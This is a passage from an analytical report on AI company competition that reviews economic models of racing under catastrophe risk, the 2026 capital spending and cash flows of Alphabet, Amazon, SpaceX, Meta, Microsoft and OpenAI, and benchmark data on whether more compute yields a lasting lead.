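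For example, if α is 30 per cent a year, β is 25 per cent, and g is one half, the companies race when the hazard is below 2.5 per cent a year. Between 2.5 and 15 per cent, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A larger danger can therefore sustain restraint in this model, whereas it had no effect in Tan's. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own profits, so a hazard of 2 per cent a year would not slow these two companies, even though it would alarm everyone else.

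In the middle range, the threat that both will race from then on if either is caught speeding up can keep both companies pacing. The threat weakens when companies can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and cause danger, only when its developer deploys it. A company can then race in secret until deployment and keep the lead after its rival finds out. By their formulas, with a discount rate of 10 per cent and the growth figures above, pacing survives a detection lag of about six months if the hazard is 3 per cent a year, and about two and a half years if it is 5 per cent. An outside evaluator who reports on undeployed models would shorten this lag.

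*Racing to Ruin* models companies that develop AI at full speed until they stop for good, and assumes that the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it. If the companies can see each other stop, they go at least as far as a company would if its rival had never started, and no further than a company would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. In one example, with parameters chosen for illustration, these limits are 1.9 and 3.5 units of development. Both would be 1.0 if the companies split the market evenly whatever they did, so in this example the contest for market share makes them go at least 1.9 times as far. Impatience does not affect either limit, because the discount rate drops out when a company compares the growth in profits from continuing with the hazard.

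Impatience matters when a stop is slow to detect, because a company that stops first must wait for its rival to notice. In another illustrative case, two companies may race forever if detection takes more than 15 units of time on average. Faster detection can also hinder stopping if each company thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops. It encourages a company to stop first, since a reasonable rival will soon follow, but it also means that a company loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both companies wait for that proof, neither stops. With odds of about 1 to 11 that the rival is reasonable, the companies can agree on a date to stop when detection takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, and it is worthwhile for one company to stop first when detection takes less than about 0.6. Neither method works for detection times in between.

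### Competition, impatience and harm to rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that each divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first. If more companies share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

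*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each of several causes contributes to the speed of AI development. In its model, three developers each decide what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that second stage early improves a developer's odds of a commercial prize, a catastrophe destroys all three developers' stakes, and each developer discounts later profits at 3 per cent a year. The starting figures, a period of 18 months at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

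Gan asks how much one more month of development must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, before a developer accepts the delay. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the three developers would accept it for a cut of 0.0025, all of which is due to impatience. A racing developer requires a cut of 0.0825. Of the extra 0.08, 0.005 arises because the developer ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, and 0.075 because it wants the prize.

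| What the developers take into account | Compute spent on research (%) | Length of period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only their own share of the harm | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| The prize, and all the harm from their own research | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| No contest for the prize, and only their own share of the harm | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

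How much of the danger the contest explains depends on whether it is removed before or after the developers start to count all the harm. Removing it first closes 91 per cent of the gap between a 75 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, while removing it second closes 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the calculation starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

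These figures are weak evidence that rivalry is the main cause. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest accounts for whatever impatience and harm to rivals leave unexplained. The developers' payoffs also leave out customers' payments during the period, which could explain a lot of spending. And if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give general estimates with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, although he argues that the chance in a full-speed race should be higher.

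None of these models fully measures harm to the public. Tan's planner adds up only two players' losses, and the common rule in Gan's model serves only the three developers.

### What the results depend on

A race can be dangerous even if the winner does not take everything. In Gan's model, a year's head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by only 2.5, and half the value at stake does not depend on winning. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, though in practice publications come late and leave things out. With immediate publication, all three developers in the model would slow to the pace of the common rule.

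The assumption of equal losses is weaker. Tan's cancellation holds only if a company loses as much from a rival's disaster as from its own. This may be true of human extinction, but after a smaller accident the company responsible would face lawsuits and lose customers. Those extra losses work like Tan's penalty and give the company a reason to wait.

Whether information helps depends on what companies can do with it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team uses what it knows to decide how little care it can get away with. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a company can retaliate if it sees a rival speed up, and this threat discourages the rival from doing so.

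The models also treat budgets as given, which limits their use for explaining investment. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies divide resources they already own. In Gan's, developers' compute doubles every six months whatever they do, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, development has no direct cost. No company in these models decides how many data centres to build. The models explain how fast companies might use their computing power, and they are relevant to capital expenditure only if more computing power gives a company a lead.

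Budgets also affect what happens when another company joins the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total budget among more companies, while Gan gives each newcomer its own compute. In both models, the danger rises with the number of companies. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers and 81 per cent with four.

### Slowing down alone

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the usual reply to calls for a halt: if we don't build it, they will. A company can add that its rivals are less careful, so slowing down would make the world less safe.

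The argument is coherent and fits within Tan's model. Suppose that in the earlier example a company thinks its own AGI would be 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Going first then reduces the expected loss from disaster by 20, which is more than the 10 it costs to deploy, so the company would rather deploy an AGI that earned it nothing than let its rival deploy one. If the loss from disaster were 2,000, the reduction would be 200, so the companies most afraid of disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

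Two rivals can each believe that they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Both then deploy sooner than they otherwise would, which leaves less time for safety research. A company that wants the prize anyway also has a motive to believe it is the more careful one.

A developer that slows down alone can also reduce the danger. When one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. However, Gan's developers are all equally careful, so the model cannot show what would happen if the safest one slowed down.

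A company that slows down may also lose little by it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a slight lead slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, then races again. Against a rival that never slows, it earns only 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing throughout. If the rival had also slowed once it caught up, both companies would have done better than by racing. A company therefore has to judge whether its rival would join the pause or use it to get ahead. The pauses of 2026 offer a few real cases.

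## What the accounts show about spending and who pays for it

AI developers' budgets, which the race models take as given, have grown sharply. Alphabet plans to spend nearly four times as much on capital expenditure in 2026 as it did in 2024, and Amazon nearly three times. By the autumn of 2026, both companies were spending more on property and equipment than their businesses brought in.

### How much each company spends

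Published totals for the same company often differ, mainly because some include leases and others do not. A finance lease lets a company use a building or machine for most of the asset's life, and accountants treat it much like a purchase with borrowed money. For Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026, Finance.ua, summarising a Financial Times report, gives $75.8 billion, and CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.3 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) includes finance leases and gives $78.7 billion. The lowest figure fits Amazon's own measure, which excludes leases and deducts incentives and the proceeds from selling equipment.

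The table below uses that measure for Amazon. Alphabet's figures also leave out leases, while Microsoft's include new finance leases and Meta's include repayments on them. Reports on SpaceX do not specify how it treats leases. Guidance for the four largest spenders comes from Fitzgerald, and the free cash flow figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta come from Finance.ua. Alphabet's quarterly figures come from its earnings release, as reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

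| $ billion, calendar years | Capex 2024 | Capex 2025 | 2026 guidance in late October | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | about 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| SpaceX, all businesses | – | 20.7 | 83–88 | 19.6 | −10.0 |
| SpaceX, AI business only | – | – | – | 16.4 | – |
| OpenAI | – | – | – | – | – |
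| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's total covers robots and satellites as well as AI. By Fitzgerald's count, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter.

A single quarter's spending can also be misleading. Amazon spent roughly $172 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its guidance leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, far less than it spent in the third. Either a lot of equipment arrived early or Amazon will exceed its guidance. Alphabet's guidance implies a fourth-quarter jump to between $63 billion and $73 billion.

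SpaceX did not include a full-year forecast in its October results, as Gerut noted, but the press has put its 2026 capex at $88.1 billion. That matches the top of the range implied by company figures. SpaceX spent $10.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). It spent $18.4 billion in the second quarter and $19.6 billion in the third, and expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). The total for the year would therefore be between $83.1 billion and $88.1 billion. Before the results, analysts had expected about $70 billion.

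SpaceX's AI business accounted for $7.7 billion of the company's capex in the first quarter and, according to Sriram (2026) in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, $16.4 billion in the third. Musk's target for 2027 was to add 10 GW, and he was confident of doing so, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Up Nearly 10% Since IPO*. The same article cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate of about $35 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the total to about $350 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated at least $225 billion in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Both are outside estimates, and they differ too much for either to be treated as a budget.

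OpenAI publishes no audited accounts. It rents most of its compute, so its purchase commitments are the closest thing it has to a capex plan. In the autumn of 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from AWS, and the Wall Street Journal reported a $300 billion contract with Oracle. That November, Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

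In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a much lower total, about $600 billion by 2030. The two totals cover different periods. Spread evenly, the earlier one comes to $175 billion a year and the new one, over five years, to $120 billion, a drop of about a third. OpenAI still agreed that month to spend a further $100 billion with AWS over eight years. Adding these commitments to the capex in the table would count some spending twice, because a data centre that Amazon builds for OpenAI would be included in both.

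### Where the cash comes from

Alphabet's businesses generated $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter, $9.1 billion less than the company spent on property and equipment. It raised $41.1 billion by selling $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back none of its own shares, although it had been doing so a year earlier.

Data centres explain only part of the shortfall. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*) and put $3.2 billion into inventory, partly for the TPU systems it now sells. Without these two items, the shortfall would have been about $0.7 billion. But Alphabet raised more than four times the actual shortfall, which makes sense only if it expects larger ones. Even if its businesses had brought in an extra $8.4 billion, enough to cover the fine and the inventory, its planned fourth-quarter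 capex would exceed that quarter's cash by $12 billion to $22 billion. Analysts expect negative free cash flow until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable.

Customers fund a small part of the investment by paying in advance. Deferred revenue, money received for services not yet delivered, added $2.6 billion to Alphabet's cash in the quarter, about a twentieth of its capital spending.

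Amazon's free cash flow has turned negative because capex has grown much faster than operating cash flow. Operating cash flow rose by 29 per cent to $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Amazon. Free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $7.6 billion for the year to June 2026, and the outflow for the year to September was $42.4 billion.

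Profits give a poor idea of what Amazon can afford. In the second quarter it reported net income of $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion in pre-tax gains, mainly from the higher value of its stake in Anthropic. Those paper gains provided no cash to buy chips. Amazon also has less room than Alphabet to save cash by cutting payouts to shareholders, as it pays no dividend and last bought back shares in 2022. It therefore has to use its reserves or borrow, and it had already sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025.

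Most of SpaceX's money came from new shareholders. It sought up to $75 billion when it listed in June, according to Morningstar. At the end of September it held $51.0 billion more in cash than it owed, including lease liabilities, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). Its operations brought in about $9.6 billion during the quarter, partly from Starlink and from renting computing capacity to competitors. If they bring in the same amount in the fourth quarter, the planned capex will reduce SpaceX's net cash by $25 billion to $30 billion, about half or more of the September total.

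Hargreaves Lansdown, a British broker, expects SpaceX to need more cash within six months, though it thinks the company could fund itself by 2028 if things go well. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, is more optimistic, saying that new capacity pays for itself in less than a year at current prices. If he is right, SpaceX could soon stop needing outside money, but that depends on rental prices staying high while SpaceX and others add capacity.

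OpenAI depends on its investors and on the companies that build data centres for it, which have to raise the money years before OpenAI has paid the rent. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, those companies would bear part of the loss.

Meta and Microsoft fund their spending very differently. Finance.ua reports that Meta had its first negative free cash flow since it listed in 2012 and has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Meta will also put up 20 per cent of the $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, then lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so most of the cost will not appear in its capex during construction. Of the four companies Finance.ua compares, only Microsoft still had cash left over.

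### What changes when free cash flow turns negative

A company with positive free cash flow can keep building even if investors disapprove. Its share price may fall, but only its managers need to approve the next data centre. Once free cash flow turns negative, the company can keep building only while its reserves last or outsiders lend it money or buy its shares.

Outside investors can make it more expensive for a company to raise money without refusing to fund it. If a share price falls by 13 per cent, as Alphabet's did in October, the company must issue 15 per cent more shares to raise the same amount. OpenAI is more exposed, and has already had to shrink a funding round. Because the companies raise money from much the same investors, one company's bad results can also make it harder for the others to fund their plans. They might then all cut spending at once, even if none had lost customers.

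Slowing down is also difficult because much of the spending is already under contract. According to Rijo, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than five years of its operating cash flow at the present rate. It had also signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment. Against this, it had customer orders worth $567.7 billion. Some of the commitments are for things like video rights, and the payments run past 2031, so these totals don't indicate imminent trouble. But in Pindyck's terms, a company that has promised to buy next year's chips has given up much of the value of waiting to see whether it needs them.

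Most of the cost of Alphabet's investment has yet to be charged against its profit. When Alphabet buys a server, it spreads the price over six years as a charge called depreciation. In the third quarter depreciation was $8.4 billion, less than a sixth of the $51.4 billion in capex. If capex stayed at that level, quarterly depreciation would eventually rise to match it, however long the assets last. Alphabet's operating profit before depreciation was about $49 billion, so on today's revenue that much depreciation would wipe out its operating profit. Alphabet is therefore counting on a great deal of revenue growth.

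### Did they raise their plans in response to one another?

If rivalry drives the spending, we might expect a company to raise its spending plan soon after a competitor does. The order of announcements in 2026 seems at first to suggest that it does.

In the results season that began in late January, Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Alphabet then forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon announced $200 billion a day later. In April Alphabet raised its range to $180 billion to $190 billion, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, an automated summary of company results, but Amazon kept its plan. In July Alphabet raised its range again, to $195 billion to $205 billion, and Amazon then raised its plan to $220 billion. By the end of July Meta's range was $130 billion to $145 billion, and Microsoft's forecast was $175 billion.

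The order of the announcements means little, though, because it follows the order in which the companies publish their results. Amazon could not have revised a $200 billion programme of sites, chips and power in the few days after Alphabet's announcement. If it had been matching Alphabet, we might also have expected some change in April.

The increases were also very similar. From January to July, the midpoint of Alphabet's guidance rose by 11 per cent, and both Meta's midpoint and Amazon's figure rose by 10 per cent. A common cause, such as the higher memory prices that Jassy blamed for Amazon's increase, could alone explain the similarity.

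Demand rose at the same time. AWS grew by 24 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, 37 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 39 per cent in the third. Google Cloud's growth rose from 82 per cent in the second quarter to 103 per cent in the third, and its backlog of orders rose from $514 billion in July to the $567.7 billion reported in October, most of it for cloud services. This demand could have led both companies to raise their budgets even if neither was responding to the other.

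Meta raised its spending plan by about as much without having a cloud business comparable to AWS or Google Cloud, so orders from cloud customers cannot fully explain the increases. But Meta's increase is not clear evidence of rivalry either, because Meta also paid more for memory and its Muse assistant needs a lot of computing power to run.

We can write the problem as an equation for the change in one company's capex:

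ΔK = a × ΔD + b × ΔR + c × S,

where ΔD is the change in demand from its own customers, ΔR the change in its rivals' capex, and S any shock that affects them all, such as the price of memory. Rivalry in the sense of matching would make b positive. With a handful of companies and two or three revisions each, nobody can estimate b, especially as each company's capex appears on the right-hand side of the others' equations. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993: when members of a group move together, their movements alone cannot show whether they influence one another. Demand is not a clean measure here in any case, since some of the cloud backlog consists of orders from competing AI developers.

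To separate the two explanations, we would need an event that affected one company without changing the others' customers or costs. For example, a local authority might refuse Google permission for a large site, a smaller, real version of the halt in building imagined earlier. If Amazon then scaled back its plans even though its orders had not changed, it would probably be matching Google. According to the models, other signs would be building before customers have signed and accepting lower returns after a rival expands, but companies rarely publish the figures that would show either.

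October nearly provided such a test. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less. Alphabet and Amazon left their forecasts unchanged even though their cloud growth had just accelerated, which suggests that by then supply also limited what they could spend that year.

The 2026 revisions therefore look more like a common response to demand and prices than like companies matching each other. Fear of falling behind may still have helped set the original plans, and in the contest model described earlier, everyone's spending would also rise together when the prize looks bigger.

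### How investors reacted

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent on Thursday 29 October, the day after its results, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). It was their worst day since the company went public. Amazon's shares lost about 7 per cent in late trading that evening. Meta's had fallen 10 per cent since its results the week before, and Microsoft's rose at first but gave up the gain by Thursday's close, according to The Business Times.

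Alphabet's fall was not clearly a reaction to AI spending, since the company had left its capex guidance unchanged. Investors were more surprised by the slowdown in search revenue, whose growth was three percentage points below analysts' expectations. Amazon's fall is easier to attribute to AI spending, because its quarterly capex was about $20 billion above estimates, according to CNA, though its advertising sales were also disappointing.

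In July, Alphabet reported revenue 2.2 per cent above expectations and earnings far above them (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*), but its shares fell after it raised its capex forecast and reported negative free cash flow. Investors do not always react badly to higher spending. When SpaceX announced in October that it would roughly double its quarterly capex, its shares rose by as much as 8 per cent after hours. It had also beaten forecasts for revenue and profit, and was already renting out much of its new capacity.

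In the November edition of Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, 52 per cent expected at least one AI hyperscaler (an operator of very large data centres) to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase their capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The managers also reduced their technology holdings by more than in any month since 2006.

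The first result is less gloomy than it sounds because the question was whether at least one company would announce a cut. If each of five hyperscalers independently had a 14 per cent chance of announcing one, the chance of at least one announcement would be 53 per cent. A manager could therefore expect a cut somewhere and still think that any particular company would probably not make one. Even a small cut caused by late suppliers, like Microsoft's in October, might count, depending on how one reads the question. The 16 per cent figure is about what managers want from companies in general, so it is not a forecast of AI spending.

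Customers seemed much less worried, at least in the summer. Between May and July, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut its AI budget, and 73 per cent of the large companies in its benchmark expected to raise theirs over the next year. These plans don't commit the companies to spending, however, and the survey took place before share prices fell in the autumn.

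### The fibre boom

Investors often compare the present spending with the fibre-optic cable boom of the late 1990s. Companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Level 3 laid cable across the United States and under the oceans, largely with borrowed money. Many in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean more than twelvefold growth in a year. WorldCom did much to spread this claim. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year.

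Each builder planned as if it would carry a large part of that traffic. Better equipment also let a single strand of glass carry far more data, so the industry needed fewer strands than it had laid. Prices collapsed, Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and much of the cable lay unused for years.

Two differences from the fibre build-out favour today's AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have large, profitable businesses to help fund their spending, which most of the fibre builders lacked, though SpaceX and particularly OpenAI rely more on outside money. The capacity is also in use. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Hargreaves Lansdown says rental rates for computing capacity are rising.

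If demand falls short, chips will be much worse to own than fibre-optic cable. Unused fibre stayed usable until traffic caught up, and later owners bought it cheaply and used it. A cable written off over 25 years loses 12 per cent of its book value in three idle years, while a server written off over six years loses half. Six years may be too long an estimate. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because technology was advancing faster. A chip's market value can fall more quickly than its book value when a new generation does the same work with less power.

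In the third quarter, about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 per cent on data centres. The parts of a data centre have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The buildings and power connections could outlast a slump, much as fibre did, but a company that built too early would have to buy most of the machines again.

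## Measurements of whether more computing power buys a lead

A company that buys servers to get ahead of its rivals has about six years to profit from them, so the size and length of any lead matter. The 2020 scaling curve gives developers good reason to expect better models from more compute, but the developer with the most compute won't necessarily have the best model. Two public indices rank models on common tests, and we can compare these rankings with estimates of compute.

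### How the indices work

Once the best models all score near 100 per cent on a test, it no longer tells them apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gets around this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its approach from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a test is

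1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is its slope, meaning how sharply the test separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the scores alone, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose two models with ECIs of 161 and 155 take a test with a difficulty of 158. If the test has a slope of 0.21, as Epoch estimates for the ARC-AGI puzzles, the models should score about 65 and 35 per cent. If the slope is 0.08, as it is for a machine-learning test called WeirdML, they should score about 56 and 44 per cent. The same six-point gap in ECI can therefore mean a difference of about 30 percentage points on one test and 12 on another.

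The ECI overrates models that developers have trained to do well on particular tests. Some of the test scores used in the index also come from the developers themselves, though Epoch adds its own tests and independent results to limit cherry-picking. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded and helped to write the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

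The other index is a weighted average from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each in version 5.0.1, using nine tests in all. One of the most heavily weighted tests, at 15 per cent, gives models tasks from business projects that last several weeks. In version 4.3, from September 2026, coding and science each counted for 20 per cent.

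Scores from different versions of the tests are not comparable. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points. By the time OpenAI had replaced the model, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gave it 57, probably because the tests had changed. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, therefore stores each version's scores separately.

### Where the companies stand

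The scores below all come from the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used in a July 2026 analysis. The last column gives the range that Epoch considers 90 per cent likely to contain the newer model's true score.

| Company | Model in August 2025 | ECI | Model in June 2026 | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
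| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.1 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

Google was six points behind OpenAI in June 2026, but it had released Gemini 3.1 Pro only two weeks after OpenAI first passed Gemini's score. xAI was much further behind. OpenAI's GPT-5 had beaten Grok 4.3 Beta's score eight months before xAI released the Grok model.

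The Artificial Analysis index is more informative about Amazon. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored six companies above 50 points, including xAI, whose new Grok 4.5 scored 54, but not Amazon or Google. Within three months, xAI had gone from well behind Google on one index to ahead of it on the other, though some of that change may come from the different tests. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second and found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon improved slightly on Gemini 4 Carbon.

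### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Epoch counts 17 further leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, whose median time in first place was about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures understate how secure first place was, because many of the new leading models came from the company that was already ahead. GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, which scored half a point more. By the scores and release dates in Epoch's table, OpenAI led from 10 June 2025 to the end of June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4.

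OpenAI's year in front was also less impressive than it sounds, because Epoch treats any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error. A customer would hardly notice some of the resulting leads. GPT-5.2 Pro ended Google's 23 days in front by scoring 1.3 points higher, and in June 2026 OpenAI was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic.

Competitors with much less money are also close behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI. The real gap may be larger, because some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for the tests. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since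 2023, and never by less than four. A company that depends on charging more for the best model therefore has only months before customers can get something similar for the cost of running it.

### Compute and rank

xAI has the largest AI data centre in operation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* put Colossus 2 first in September 2026, at about 0.95 GW. xAI has built at remarkable speed, but none of its models had led the ECI by the end of June 2026. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, in the middle of the 58-day lead of OpenAI's o3-pro, and did not end it. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, however, Grok 4 did take first place, with 73 points to 70 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether xAI has ever led therefore depends on the index.

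Epoch also estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training some of the models it ranks. The next table gives these estimates as multiples of GPT-5's 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Model | Released | Training compute (GPT-5 = 1) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 7.6 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 1 | 150.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 0.5 | 141.8 |
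| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 0.23 | 144.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 0.15 | 149.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 0.09 | 148.4 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 make the best comparison because they came out a month apart. If Epoch is right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Eight months later, DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh as much compute. Training methods improve, so a follower can reach a given level with less compute than the company that reached it first.

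A company can also surpass its own larger model using less training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argued that OpenAI got a better return from refining a smaller model after its initial training. OpenAI could probably have applied the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have taken more time and compute. It was under pressure from competitors to release something, which may have led it to choose a smaller training run.

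These comparisons are weak evidence, however. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative" and gives none for most other closed models, because developers no longer publish the figures. There are also very few companies to compare. Rankings of four companies by compute and by capability would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, so even a perfect match would prove little. The companies also differ in their researchers, training data and methods, and Raschka warns that we cannot tell from a difference in scores which of a model's features caused it. Causation may also run the other way, since a company with a good model finds it easier to raise money for chips.

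Amazon is an even weaker test than xAI. It has enormous computing capacity and no model near the top, but much of that capacity serves customers, including Anthropic, which trains Claude, a leading model, on Amazon's chips. The capacity of xAI's site is also an imprecise measure of the compute behind Grok, because SpaceX leases capacity to competitors. Epoch ranks single sites, which favours a company that concentrates its chips in one place over one like Google that spreads them across many.

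### What else the capacity buys

A supporter of building more data centres could argue that xAI's new computing power has not yet had time to improve its models. After the chips arrive, a developer has to get them working together, then train, refine and test a model. Most of what xAI built in 2026 could not have contributed to a model released that April. Grok 4.5's better results in July fit this explanation, as does one of the results that Artificial Analysis published in September. On a test of business workflows, Grok 4.6 scored 67 per cent, compared with 69 for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for OpenAI's previous model. xAI's 2027 models will be a fairer test of Colossus 2 than its models so far.

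Training released models also uses only a small part of developers' computing power. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research spending went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. The compute used in a final training run may therefore be a poor measure of how much a company needed to find the right method. xAI could have used more compute than OpenAI to train one model and still have run fewer experiments.

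Extra compute can also improve a finished model. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra at several levels of effort, and the higher levels let it work longer on each question. In the September tests, the cost per task rose from $0.82 at the lowest level to $3.26 at the highest, and the score rose with it. A developer short of chips may have to ration the higher levels or charge more for them.

Customers consider price as well as rank. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in September, but Astra cost less than half as much per task. Amazon and Google's cloud business also earn money from other companies' models, so the rankings are only a partial test of whether they should build more computing capacity. The rankings matter more to OpenAI, which depends on its investors.

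### Whether a short lead could grow

All this assumes that a lead of a few weeks is worth only a few weeks of sales. It would be worth much more if the leader could use its better model to speed up its research.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect would have to be to widen the gap much. Suppose the follower starts six ECI points behind and gains 15 points a year, about the recent pace of the best models. If each point of the gap made the leader's research 1 per cent faster, the gap would grow to only seven points in a year. At 5 per cent per point, it would grow to nearly 13. Both figures ignore copying, which would help the follower catch up.

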